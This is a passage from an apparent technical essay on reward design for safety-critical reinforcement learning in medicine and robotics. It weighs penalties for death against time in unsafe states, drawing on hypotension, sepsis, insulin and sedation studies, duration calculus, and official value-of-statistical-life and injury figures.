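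The first minutes of low blood pressure during surgery seem to matter most for the kidneys. Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Association of Intraoperative Hypotension with Acute Kidney Injury after Elective Noncardiac Surgery*, analysed 5,127 patients in Toronto, of whom 6.3% developed kidney injury within two days of surgery. Before adjustment for other risk factors, the logarithm of the odds of injury rose quickly over the first ten minutes of low pressure and slowly after that, which resembles a penalty that levels off. After adjustment, the odds were 2.3 times as high for patients who spent 11 to 20 minutes below 55 mmHg as for those without low pressure, and 3.5 times as high for those who spent more than 20 minutes below it.

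Results for heart injury look more like a grace period, in which short exposures count as exactly zero harm. In *Association between intraoperative hypotension and myocardial injury after vascular surgery*, van Waes, Van Klei and colleagues (2016) found that a 40% fall in elderly patients' blood pressure from its level before anaesthesia was associated with heart injury only when it lasted more than 30 minutes in total. *The burden of perioperative hypertension/hypotension*, a systematic review, includes figures from a 2020 study that measured exposure as the area under 65 mmHg. The odds ratio for heart injury was 1.03 for areas up to 25 mmHg-minutes, 1.09 up to 78, 1.37 up to 198 and 1.51 above that. The first two ratios are statistically indistinguishable from no effect, but they are weak support for a grace period because the uncertainty around the first also allows a 38% increase in the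 odds.

Any grace period also seems to depend on how far blood pressure falls. *Intraoperative hypotension and the risk of postoperative adverse outcomes* (2018), a review of 42 articles, found reports of higher risk after at least ten minutes below 80 mmHg, after shorter periods below 70, and after any time below 50 to 55. A single grace period would therefore be too strict for mild drops or too lenient for deep ones.

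Saugel, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management*, conclude that injury depends on both the severity and duration of low pressure. They think most of the harm comes from brief periods of very low pressure rather than long periods of moderately low pressure. The deepest drop and the area under a threshold are most strongly associated with injury. The area is the same for ten minutes at 5 mmHg below the threshold and one minute at 50 below, so it may still give too little weight to deep drops. Raising the depth to a power above 1, as in the toxic load formula, would give them more. *Relationship between Intraoperative Hypotension, Defined by Either Reduction from Baseline or Absolute Thresholds* (2017) uses the lowest pressure that lasted for a total of 1, 3, 5 or 10 minutes instead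 of the single lowest reading, so one faulty reading can't determine the score.

All these figures are associations, and the trials that Saugel and colleagues describe give reason to doubt that every minute of low blood pressure causes harm. In a trial of 458 high-risk patients, doctors kept the pressure above either 75 or 60 mmHg. The higher target cut the median time below 65 mmHg from 23 minutes to 9. Serious complications occurred in 48% of patients in that group and 52% in the other, a difference that chance could explain. In a trial of 7,490 patients, a higher target cut the median time between 60 and 79 mmHg from 56 minutes to 25, but 14% of both groups had a major vascular complication. Deep drops were apparently rare in both groups, so this trial provides little evidence about their effects.

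A smaller trial of 298 patients had a better result. When doctors kept each patient's blood pressure within 10% of its resting value, 38% of patients had organ dysfunction with widespread inflammation, compared with 52% under routine care. The threshold for an unsafe state may therefore need to differ between patients. Saugel and colleagues still recommended keeping at-risk patients above 60 mmHg, and larger trials were under way when they wrote.

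A designer who took c from the observational studies could therefore be penalizing minutes that do no harm. An automated controller penalized for every minute of low pressure will give more fluids and drugs to avoid it, and these may do harm themselves. Sun and colleagues could not tell whether the low pressure or its treatment had injured the kidneys.

### Limiting the share of time

Researchers also divide the area under a threshold by the total monitoring time, which gives a time-weighted average. *Postoperative hypotension in patients recovering from noncardiac surgery* reports duration, area and time-weighted average for 378 patients whose blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg after surgery. The medians were 180 minutes of low pressure, an area of 836 mmHg-minutes and a time-weighted average of 0.32 mmHg. The average is small because it spreads the low pressure over days of monitoring. A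 system that minimises this average can improve its score by adding safe hours at the end, even though the patient has still spent three hours at low pressure.

Computer scientists worked around this problem by limiting the share of unsafe time in every sufficiently long interval. In 1991, Zhou Chaochen, Tony Hoare and Anders Ravn published the duration calculus, a logic for reasoning about how long systems spend in particular states. *An extended duration calculus for hybrid real-time systems* (Zhou, Ravn and Hansen, 1993) extended it to systems that combine software with continuous physical processes.

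The standard example is a gas burner, which leaks whenever gas flows without a flame. This happens briefly at every ignition and again whenever the flame fails. Hansen and Zhou, in *Duration Calculus*, assume that ventilation prevents a dangerous build-up if gas leaks for no more than one-twentieth of any interval that lasts at least a minute. For an interval from time b to time e, in seconds, the requirement is

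if e − b ≥ 60, then 20 × ∫ Leak(t) dt ≤ e − b

Leak(t) is 1 while gas is leaking and 0 otherwise, so the integral from b to e is the total number of seconds of leaking in that interval. Without a minimum interval length, every leak would break the rule as soon as it began, because gas leaks 100% of the time during the leak's first tenth of a second.

Hansen and Zhou then give two design rules. The burner must detect and stop any leak within one second, and after a leak it must wait 30 seconds before switching the gas on again. Any 60-second interval can then include at most two full leaks, or 2 seconds of leaking gas, and the requirement allows 3 seconds. Three full leaks total 3 seconds and need an interval of at least 63 seconds, for which the limit is 3.15 seconds. Over longer periods, the maximum share of time spent leaking falls towards 1 second in 31, well below the limit of one-twentieth.

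The requirement allows up to 180 seconds of leaking in an hour if the leaks are spread out, but never 4 seconds in a row. A limit on the hourly average would allow all 180 seconds at once. The rule is much stricter about one long exposure than about many short ones, which suits a harm that clears between exposures, as gas does in a ventilated room, but is a poor fit for damage that accumulates over a lifetime. The rule also doesn't permit a longer leak in exchange for more heating, and it treats a burner that leaks slightly too much the same as one that never stops leaking. Later work in machine learning uses a related idea, budgets of unsafe time.

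With such rules, engineers can prove that a design is acceptable before they build it. *Model-Checking Discrete Duration Calculus* shows that a program can do this automatically for part of the calculus, and that this part is expressive enough to describe the gas burner. The proof is only as reliable as the model, and the one-twentieth limit is an assumption about ventilation that somebody would have to check by measurement.

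### Harm that outlasts the exposure

A running penalty stops when the person leaves the unsafe state, but the injury may appear or persist afterward. In Sun and colleagues' study, the low blood pressure occurred during the operation and the kidney injury appeared over the next two days. A system that penalizes only minutes of low pressure treats two equally long exposures the same, even if one leaves no trace and the other permanently damages the kidneys.

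Lasting injury therefore needs its own term:

Expected harm = D × (probability of death) + c × (expected minutes of exposure) + I × (probability of lasting injury)

I is the penalty for the injury, and c now covers only the distress and reversible effects of the exposure itself. Suppose c is 1 point per minute and I is 200 points, and that smoke causes no lasting injury in the first ten minutes but adds a 2% chance of one with each minute after that. Leaving deaths aside, the penalty for a 10-minute exposure is 10 points. The penalty for a 15-minute exposure is 35 points, with 15 for the time and 20 for the 10% chance of lasting injury. The extra five minutes add 25 points, compared with 5 under the running penalty alone.

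The designer could instead keep applying the penalty c for as long as the injury lasts. But with γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the total penalty for a lifetime of injury would never exceed the undiscounted penalty for ten seconds. The task may also end long before the injury shows. Applying I when the exposure occurs avoids both problems, though the system then needs an estimate of how likely the exposure is to cause the injury. The designer also has to avoid counting the same injury in both c and I.

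A long-lasting harm can be reversible, as with a broken leg that may take months to heal completely, while a brief exposure can permanently destroy someone's hearing. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, treat duration and reversibility as separate attributes of a harm and argue that its ethical severity rises sharply when it is both long-lasting and irreversible. Of the eleven ethical theories they compare, utilitarianism gives great weight to duration because suffering accumulates, whereas an ethics of duty gives it little because a wrongful act is wrong however long its effects last. Reversibility matters to pragmatists because an irreversible harm removes future options, but it is a minor factor on a rights-based view.

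These ratings are the authors' own reading of the theories, and they don't provide a formula for how sharply severity should rise. Adding a penalty for irreversibility also risks double counting. If I already includes every year that a permanent injury will last, it includes most of what makes permanence bad. The penalty must then represent something else, such as the loss of any chance to correct a mistaken judgement about how bad the injury was.

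## Combining death and duration in one score

If an objective subtracts D for a death and c for each minute a person spends in an unsafe state, a death also stops the per-minute penalty because it ends the episode. The score is therefore higher if the person dies whenever they would otherwise have spent more than D/c further minutes in the unsafe state.

### When a death improves the score

Suppose someone has n more minutes in the unsafe state and will then be safe. If they survive, the running penalty comes to c × n. If they die now, the objective subtracts D and nothing more. Without discounting, the death scores better if

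D < c × n

With a discount factor γ, and with c and n counted in steps, it scores better if D is below c(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ). For an unsafe state that would never end, the condition becomes

D < c/(1 − γ)

With D = 1,000, c = 1 per minute and no discounting, the limit is 1,000 minutes, or 16 hours 40 minutes. Suppose a rescue robot is pumping air to someone trapped under rubble, who has to breathe thin smoke until a crew arrives in 20 hours. If the robot keeps pumping, the person survives and the penalty is 1,200 points. If it stops, the person dies at once and the penalty is 1,000, so the robot stops pumping.

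The running penalty distorts the robot's choices well before that limit. Preventing a death now improves the score by only D − c × n, because the running penalty keeps accruing while the survivor is exposed. With ten hours of smoke left, the improvement is 400 points instead of 1,000. The robot then accepts an extra 1% chance of immediate death to shorten the exposure by just over 4 minutes, whereas under the stated weights it should accept that risk only to shorten the exposure by at least 10 minutes.

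A poor chance of survival makes this worse. Suppose the person survives the n minutes with probability s and otherwise dies at the end of them. Keeping them alive has an expected penalty of c × n + (1 − s) × D, which is more than D if

D < c × n / s

At a 10% chance of survival, the robot stops pumping if the crew is more than 100 minutes away. If the person is certain to die, no finite D is large enough to keep the robot pumping, because an earlier death always avoids some running penalty. With discounting, delay also shrinks the penalty for death, so hastening a certain death scores better only if D is below c/(1 − γ), however long the person has left.

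A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 would keep pumping, but only because it hardly counts the smoke. It scores an endless exposure as a sixth of a point. If the designer raises γ to 0.9999986 to correct this, an endless exposure counts as nearly 1,200 points of harm, and a death again scores better than that.

The person under the rubble would presumably rather wait for the crew. A designer could reply that if 1,000 minutes in this state are as bad as death, then 1,200 minutes are worse, and people do rate some health states as worse than death. But a designer who sets c for a half-hour task is probably weighing a few minutes of smoke against a small risk, and the objective then multiplies c by 1,200.

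### Repairs and their side effects

Designers can change the objective so that a death no longer reduces the total penalty. The table shows the trapped person's score for a 24-hour task, without discounting. Higher scores are better, and D is 1,000 unless the row lists another value.

| Objective | Rescued after 20 hours | Dies at once | Dies after 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic form | −1,200 | −1,000 | −2,200 |
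| Running penalty continues after death | −1,200 | −2,440 | −2,440 |
| D raised to 1,500 | −1,200 | −1,500 | −2,700 |
| 2 points for every minute alive | +1,680 | −1,000 | +200 |
| Survivors only | −1,200 | No score | No score |

Thomas and colleagues continued the running penalty after death by applying their penalty K at every step after a failure, but this makes the total penalty for a death depend on when the designer ends the task. A death at the start loses 2,440 points in a 24-hour task but 5,320 in a 72-hour one. If some unsafe states are worse than others, the penalty after death also has to match the penalty for the worst of them, or a death will still improve the score of someone in that state.

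Raising D above the largest possible running total, here 1,440, protects anyone who is sure to survive. Protecting someone with a 1% chance of surviving the full 24 hours would require a D above 144,000. With D that high, the robot would leave a person in smoke for a whole day to avoid an extra 1% chance of death, and it would still have an incentive to hasten a certain death.

Giving 2 points for every minute a person is alive ranks outcomes the same way as deducting 2 points for every minute after death, because the two scores always differ by 2,880. The rankings match only if the reward continues for the full 24 hours. In many tasks, a successful rescue ends the episode and stops the reward. The robot then gains a net 1 point for each minute someone stays alive in smoke, so it scores best by leaving them there.

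Scoring only survivors is the worst of these fixes. Suppose nine people spend 10 minutes each in smoke and a tenth person spends 100, for an average of 19. If the tenth person dies, the survivors' average falls to 10, so the robot gets a better score by letting the worst-off person die.

Training data can leave out deaths in the same way. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) describes an earlier sedation system that learned from 2,464 patients, all of whom had left hospital successfully. The policy in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2019) finds the 300 most similar past cases, discards the patients who died and copies the treatment of the rest. It recommended no treatment about twice as often as doctors did. Peng, Ding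 and colleagues suggest that the untreated survivors may have been healthier to begin with.

### Counting days off the ventilator

Researchers running intensive care trials face the same problem when a treatment changes both how long patients need a ventilator and how many die. They can combine the two outcomes by counting ventilator-free days, the days within a fixed period when a patient is alive and breathing without a ventilator.

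Suppose the period is 28 days and anyone who dies scores 0. A patient who survives but needs the ventilator throughout also scores 0, so the two outcomes count as equally bad. The measure can also favour the deadlier of two treatments. If 10% of patients die under treatment A and the survivors average 14 ventilator-free days, the overall average is 12.6. If 15% die under treatment B and the survivors average 16, the overall average is 13.6, so treatment B scores higher even though five more patients per 100 die.

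Scoring a death as −1 separates it from survival on a ventilator but hardly changes the averages, which become 12.5 and 13.45. A death would have to score below −20 to put treatment A ahead. The −1 matters more if researchers rank all the patients and compare ranks, because any negative number puts deaths last. But ranking doesn't record how much worse a death is, so a treatment with more deaths can still come out ahead if enough of its survivors rank higher.

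The count of ventilator-free days is also difficult to use as a reward. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) considered a published reward based on this count for a system that adjusts ventilators, but in their records it gave feedback too rarely for efficient training.

### Sepsis treatment

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Several research groups have used hospital records to train systems that choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a 2018 system by Komorowski and colleagues that earned 100 points if the patient was still alive 90 days after sepsis began. Xu and colleagues use a common variant that gives 100 points if the patient survives intensive care and −100 if the patient dies there.

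These rewards have no running penalty that a death could cut short. They also give no weight to how long organ failure lasts. According to the 2021 review, such rewards are simpler and harder to specify wrongly, but a single number at the end makes learning less efficient and estimates of a policy's value less reliable.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) gave 15 points for surviving intensive care and −15 for dying there, and added rewards along the way. These depend on lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and on the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), which reuses this design, lists the weights:

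- −0.025 for each step in which the SOFA score is above zero and does not change
- −0.125 for each point by which the SOFA score rises, and the same amount back for each point by which it falls
- −2 × tanh(change in lactate), where the tanh function limits the gain or loss to 2 points per step

The 30-point difference between death and survival equals the penalty for 1,200 steps of unchanged organ failure, or 200 days at four hours a step, as in Peng and colleagues' version of the records. Letting a patient die to avoid further running penalties would therefore almost never raise the total score. But nobody judged that 200 days of organ failure are as bad as death. The 2017 paper's stated reason for the weights was to keep the running rewards from outweighing the final one.

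The running terms also measure time in organ failure badly. The system loses 0.025 points for each step that a patient's SOFA score stays at 6, but it loses nothing over time if the score alternates between 6 and 7, because the penalty for each rise cancels the reward for each fall and the 0.025 penalty applies only when the score is unchanged. The lactate term has a larger flaw. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the system loses 2 points. If it then falls by 1 in each of four steps, the system gains about 6. The system has then gained about 4 points overall, more than a quarter of the reward for survival, although the patient's lactate is back where it started.

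*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) fixed the first flaw by subtracting 0.1 times the SOFA score itself at each step. Survival adds 25 points and death subtracts 25. Leaving aside the terms for change, a patient with a score of 10 loses 1 point per step, so 50 steps cancel the 50-point difference between survival and death. With four-hour steps, that would be just over eight days. Penalizing the score itself has therefore brought the exchange rate down to a length of time that a patient could plausibly spend in intensive care.

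Peng and colleagues dropped both D and c. Their reward at each step is the fall in the patient's log-odds of death, as predicted by a model with a test accuracy of 73.1%. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between the first and last predictions, so neither the length of the illness nor whether the patient actually died affects the total. They trained on records of 15,415 adults, 1,880 of whom died. Their best policy, which switches between two methods, had an estimated value of 5.0 or 5.7, depending on the estimator, compared with 3.8 for the doctors, but the advantage sometimes disappeared when they resampled the test data.

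More recent work still relies on organ-failure scores. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sepsis reward from a smooth version of SOFA and measures it per unit of physical time, which avoids the step-length error described earlier. But part of SOFA depends on the vasopressor dose, so a system can improve that part of the score by giving less of the drug, even if the patient's circulation is no better.

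### A simulated patient who neither heals nor dies

Petersen, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Precision medicine as a control problem*, trained a controller on a computer model of the immune system instead of hospital records. At each step, the controller raises or lowers the activity of 12 cytokines, the molecules immune cells use to signal each other. It gains 250 points if the simulated patient heals and loses 250 if the patient dies. Before either outcome, it gains up to 1 point for each percentage point of tissue damage it repairs and loses up to 12 points per step for the doses it gives.

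They wanted the running terms to be about 100 times smaller than the final reward, but that ratio compares the final reward with a single step, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. At 1 point per step, 500 steps of treatment subtract as many points as the difference between healing and death. Their discount factor of 0.99 increases the imbalance. At the start of treatment, a recovery 500 steps away adds less than 2 points, while the doses given before it subtract about 99.

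Early in training, the controller learned to stall. Hardly any simulated patients healed or died, and most episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit, about 20 simulated days. Reaching the limit earned no reward, but it avoided the 250-point loss for a death. After about 1,000 episodes, the controller began to heal patients, usually within about 500 steps.

Petersen and colleagues judged the trained controller by deaths instead of reward. Mortality fell from 46% to 0% in the type of simulated patient it had trained on, and average mortality fell from 46% to 0.8% across 500 other types. They recorded each outcome after at least 12 simulated hours without treatment, so a controller could not pass by only keeping a patient stable during treatment. The result depends on the model of the immune system. No cytokine drug has worked against sepsis in real trials, which have enrolled more than 30,000 patients.

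### Insulin and the reward for ending early

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose from rising too high, but too much insulin can lower it to a fatal level. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a system to choose an insulin dose every five minutes for 30 simulated patients. At each step the system lost points according to a risk score, which is 25 at a glucose level of 70 or 280 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and rises as glucose moves further outside that range.

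This reward is never positive, so the system could score highest by ending the episode quickly, which meant driving the patient's glucose to a dangerous level. Fox and colleagues therefore subtracted 100,000 points if glucose fell below 10 mg/dL or rose above 1,000. Without discounting, this penalty equals 4,000 steps at a risk of 25, or about 14 days. With their discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of such steps loses only 2,500 points in total, so the penalty is 40 times larger than it needs to be at that level of risk.

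In tests on six of the patients, the penalty cut the share of ten-day runs with a catastrophic failure, defined as glucose below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2%. Patients in the simulation can't eat when their glucose falls, as people normally would, so real failures should be easier to prevent.

Even with the penalty, the failure rate depended heavily on which trained version Fox and colleagues used. With the last version from training, almost half of the runs failed catastrophically. With the version that had the lowest risk in a separate validation test, nearly a fifth did. The rate dropped to 0.07% when they discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL during validation and chose the lowest-risk version from the rest. Checking directly for the worst outcome prevented failures that the penalty and the average score had not.

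To adapt a trained system to a new patient, the researchers removed the penalty and added 100 points to every step. A step with a risk of 25 then earns 75 points, so ending the episode early loses reward. This is the reward for staying alive from the table above, but here it creates no incentive to stall, because an insulin controller has no patient to discharge. The adapted systems failed in 0.22% of runs, compared with 0.07% for systems trained from scratch. The two groups also differed in starting point and length of training, so the change of reward may not explain the gap.

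Later insulin systems use very different exchange rates. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts 100 points when an episode ends in "death" and 1 point for each step in which glucose is low and not recovering, or high and still rising, so one death counts as much as 100 bad steps. But the simulation treats a patient as dead as soon as glucose falls below 70 mg/dL or exceeds 200, levels that people with diabetes often survive, so the 100 points are really a penalty for leaving a target range.

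*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) subtracts 15,000 points if predicted glucose is 39 mg/dL or lower. Its risk index is about 34 at 300 mg/dL. If the reward subtracts that index at every step, the 15,000-point penalty equals about 440 steps at 300 mg/dL. Because the penalty is based on a prediction, it comes sooner after the dose that caused the danger, much as it does in Massiani and colleagues' remedy for slow deaths.

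A penalty that works for one patient may not be enough for another. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight training methods that limit expected harm. Policies that met their limits on the training patients often broke them on new simulated patients who responded differently to insulin. A filter that predicted each dose's effect and discouraged dangerous doses raised the share of time in the healthy range by 13–14% for strong methods. The filter adjusts its predictions to each patient, whereas D and c stay the same.

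### Pain relief and survival

Sedation in intensive care involves an actual choice between suffering and survival, because drugs that relieve pain can also endanger the patient. Romero-Hernández and Camara compared a policy that considers only pain with one that considers pain and death. Their reward subtracts

w_pain × (average reported pain ÷ maximum pain) + w_death × (1 if the patient dies, otherwise 0)

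A death counts if it occurs before discharge or within 30 days afterwards. The pain-only policy uses w_death = 0, while the joint policy uses a w_death ten times w_pain.

The study used records of 47,144 intensive care stays by 30,087 adults, with 64% of the stays for training, 16% for choosing settings and 20% for the final analysis. Every hour, the policies recommend doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. The training method penalises doses that differ greatly from what doctors gave, and both policies stayed close to doctors' practice on average.

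The policies were never used to treat patients, so Romero-Hernández and Camara measured how closely each patient's actual doses matched each policy's recommendations. Patients whose doses were closer to the pain-only policy's recommendations reported less pain but were more likely to die (correlation between agreement and mortality 0.119, p < 0.0001). Patients whose doses were closer to the joint policy's recommendations were less likely to die (correlation −0.316, p < 0.0001), and the association with lower pain was also stronger.

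The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. The joint policy gave them fewer opioids than the pain-only policy did and relied more on sustained propofol. For one patient with a very high illness score, the joint policy's lower opioid doses matched clinical guidelines for fragile patients. Neither policy received diagnoses as input, so any information about the patients' condition must have come from measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results.

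These correlations don't show that the joint policy would save lives. The sickest patients are more likely to die whatever drugs they receive, and doctors' doses for them resembled the pain-only policy more and the joint policy less. This could produce a positive correlation for one policy and a negative one for the other even if the doses made no difference. Romero-Hernández and Camara call the findings preliminary and observational, and plan to test how much they depend on the settings.

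The weight of ten was chosen, along with the other settings, by how well the system's networks fitted the validation data, so it is also not a judgement about pain and death. Because the reward averages pain over the stay, one death equals ten stays at maximum pain, however long each stay is. That is 240 hours of maximum pain if each stay lasts one day, and 2,400 hours if each lasts ten. Averaging removes the incentive to end a painful stay early, but adding comfortable days at the end makes the earlier pain count for less.

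Discounting changes the ratio of death to maximum pain again. The system learned with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per hour. Measured from admission, a death at the end of a ten-day stay counts for about 0.9 instead of 10, and maximum pain throughout the stay counts for about 0.38 instead of 1, so the ratio falls from 10 to 2.4. For stays longer than about 15 days, constant maximum pain outweighs the patient's death in decisions at admission. Romero-Hernández and Camara say that their weights make a death outweigh any possible improvement in pain, but this holds only without discounting.

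### Whether mortality belongs in the reward

Xu and colleagues argue that mortality should be used to test a reward function, not included in it. In their method, medR, a language model selects important measurements from patient records and writes several candidate rewards as computer code. Each candidate adds points for improvement in a health score, gives less credit to out-of-date measurements and subtracts points for high doses. Deaths do not add or subtract points. But the language model receives each measurement's correlation with mortality, both when it selects measurements and when it writes the rewards. The method uses deaths again to choose among the candidates, and the researchers use them to check the results.

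A system that learns only from deaths may credit or blame the wrong decisions, because a strong patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. The outcome also comes long after most decisions and depends on events nobody could have foreseen at the time. A system penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might learn not to discharge patients.

Xu and colleagues ran experiments on sepsis (7,501 patients), mechanical ventilation (2,168) and dialysis (857). For sepsis patients who survived, a policy trained with only a ±100 reward for the outcome chose the same treatment as the doctors in 25.4% of steps, compared with 27.7% for the best medR policy. For ventilation, the figures were 19.8% and 24.2%. They also estimated how much reward each policy would earn under a reward function written by a separate language model. For sepsis, the outcome-only policy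 scored −45.3 and medR −12.4. For dialysis, the scores were almost equal, at −35.0 and −34.7.

This is evidence that frequent feedback helps, but it doesn't show that the reward should leave out death. A reward that combined the outcome with running terms reached 27.5% agreement for sepsis, about the same as medR. Agreement among survivors also leaves out the patients who died, which is the flaw of any score based on survivors alone. The estimated rewards measure how well a policy satisfies another model's reward function. None of these results is an estimate of how many patients would die under each policy.

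A designer who takes D out of the reward must still weigh death against other harms. medR chooses among candidates by checking how closely each one's total reward follows a score for the patient's whole course of treatment. That score adds 1 for survival to the share of time that the patient's SOFA score stays close to its starting value. One death therefore equals one whole stay with SOFA away from its starting value, whereas in the sedation study it equals ten whole stays at maximum pain. As written, the formula also lowers the score of a patient whose organs recover, because recovery moves SOFA away from its starting value.

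The method then balances this measure against two others, for up-to-date data and efficient treatment. In the sepsis task, a reward that a language model wrote without medR's guidance correlated more strongly with the survival score than medR's reward did (0.73 against 0.68), but it did worse on efficiency (0.50 against 0.69). Xu and colleagues regard medR's balance as better, but someone who cares mainly about survival could reasonably disagree.

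Their sample reward for sepsis also halves the weight of the health score every 48 hours, to discourage the system from keeping patients stable without improving them. After ten days the weight is 3%, so ignoring dose penalties, a patient who recovers fully on day ten would end with almost the same total as one who dies. The sepsis records cover at most 72 hours, when the weight is still 35%, so the experiments would not have revealed this problem.

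Xu and colleagues make a good case for judging a policy by something other than its training reward. Petersen and colleagues did so by counting deaths, and Fox and colleagues by rejecting versions that led to dangerously low glucose. But both groups kept a large penalty in the reward when training from scratch, and the penalty reduced failures in Fox and colleagues' tests.

The two 2026 studies disagree most directly about deaths after discharge. Xu and colleagues exclude them from the outcome rewards they test, on the grounds that a system should be judged only on what it can control. Romero-Hernández and Camara include them for 30 days, because a policy that reduces pain in hospital may cause harm that appears later. If neither the reward nor the test counts deaths after discharge, a system can improve its score by discharging patients too early, and its results won't show the deaths.

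## Weights from official values of life and injury

The medical researchers in the previous section mostly chose their penalties to make training work. Governments weigh deaths against time and money to decide whether a safer road or a stricter rule is worth its cost, and they publish the values they use. A designer can convert these values into D and c, but the values depend on assumptions about how large a risk is and who bears it, which may not hold for a robot or a car.

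### What the value of a statistical life measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the money a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. British officials call it the value of a prevented fatality. Suppose a guard rail lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 drivers, preventing one death a year on average. If each driver would pay $137 a year for the guard rail, the VSL is $13.7 million. Each driver has put a price on a small reduction in risk, not on their own life, and no one knows which driver the rail will save.

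Economists estimate the VSL partly from pay. If one of two otherwise identical jobs pays $1,000 more a year and adds a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, then each year 10,000 workers in the riskier job together earn an extra $10 million and, on average, one more of them dies. The VSL is then $10 million. Dangerous jobs are often also dirty, tiring or likely to cause injuries, and if economists don't separate out the extra pay for these, the estimate is too high. It is too low if workers underestimate the danger or have no better offers. The prices people pay for safety equipment, such as smoke alarms, provide similar evidence.

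Researchers can also ask people what they would pay for a stated reduction in risk, instead of inferring it from their choices. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) describes the same choice of methods for valuing time. Researchers may mismeasure the circumstances of real choices. A survey lets them control the circumstances exactly, but people may be unrealistic about what they would do.

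Both methods calculate the VSL by extrapolating from small risks. This assumes that ten times the risk is worth ten times the money, which is plausible for risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. But a worker who accepts $1,000 for an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death would probably refuse $5 million for a 50% risk, and most people would not accept any sum for certain death. The VSL is therefore not a price for killing a particular person.

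### Current US values

The US Department of Transportation set its value of a statistical life (VSL) at $5.8 million in 2008, according to *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2011). After a review of newer studies, the department's *VSL Guidance 2013* (2013) raised the value to $9.1 million for 2012 and assumed that it grows in proportion to real income. The page for the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) lists $13.7 million for 2024 and $14.2 million for 2025. The 2025 figure is the latest and took effect in March 2026.

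The 56% increase since 2012 comes entirely from inflation and income growth, because the department still uses the 2013 method. The research behind the current number is therefore more than a decade old. The uncertainty is also large. The Alaska Department of Transportation's *KABCO Values Effective April 1, 2024* (2024) lists a VSL of $12.5 million, with $7.5 million and $17.5 million for testing whether a conclusion depends on the exact value. A designer could do the same by checking the system's behaviour at 0.6 and 1.4 times the chosen D.

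The main recent change in how the department values lives saved is a higher discount rate for future lives. Guidance for grant applications from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) discounted most benefits by 3.1% a year. According to the department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a May 2025 update revised the rate after the White House budget office reinstated its 1992 rules, and applicants now discount all benefits by 7% a year. The department also stopped recommending a monetary value for carbon dioxide emissions, but kept its values for fine particles and other pollutants that damage health.

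At $13.7 million a life, preventing a death 20 years from now was worth $7.4 million at the old discount rate of 3.1% and is worth $3.5 million at the new one. One example in the department's training slides is a $50 million project to separate a road from a railway at a crossing where seven people have died in ten years. Over ten years of operation, the project's benefits are 1.4 times its costs at the new rate. At the old rate they would be 1.7 times its costs, although the project would save the same people in the same years.

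Annual discounting matters for roads and bridges but hardly at all for a robot whose task lasts minutes. For a robot that acts ten times a second, a discount rate of 7% a year corresponds to a discount factor, γ, of about 0.9999999998 per step. Official practice does not support a γ of 0.99 per step as a judgement about harm.

### Injuries as fractions of a death

Official analysts value an injury by multiplying the VSL by a fraction that depends on the injury's severity. They measure severity on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which rates a person's worst injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (not survivable). FMCSA, the US agency that regulates trucks and buses, lists the current fractions in *Crash Cost Methodology 2025*. The table compares them with European figures from EUROCONTROL's *Value of a statistical injury* and older US figures from *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*,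 an analysis of a proposed rule on protecting people in crashes.

| Worst injury | FMCSA fraction | Injuries equal to one death | Older US fraction | European share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | 333 | 0.0028 | 0% |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | 21 | 0.0437 | 4% |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | 9.5 | 0.0808 | 10% |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | 3.8 | 0.2008 | 26% |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | 1.7 | 0.6682 | 59% |
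| 6, not survivable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The 0% for minor injuries is rounded. EUROCONTROL values such an injury at €12,900, about 0.3% of its value for a death. A designer who copied the percentage instead of the euro amounts would give minor injuries a weight of zero.

The older fractions compare total costs, including lost work, while FMCSA's fractions measure lost quality of life. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs separately. A designer who wants to add such costs has to check what the VSL already includes. The older analysis counts household work and after-tax earnings as part of the VSL, so a separate penalty for a dead person's lost wages would count the same loss twice.

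Duration can also be counted twice. To produce ratings of this kind, US researchers had doctors predict how long a victim would spend at each level of impairment, in the first year and for many years afterwards, in areas such as mobility, pain and daily living. A penalty of 0.105 × D for a serious injury therefore already includes duration. It works like the one-off penalty I from the earlier section on time, and the system should not also subtract c for every day of recovery.

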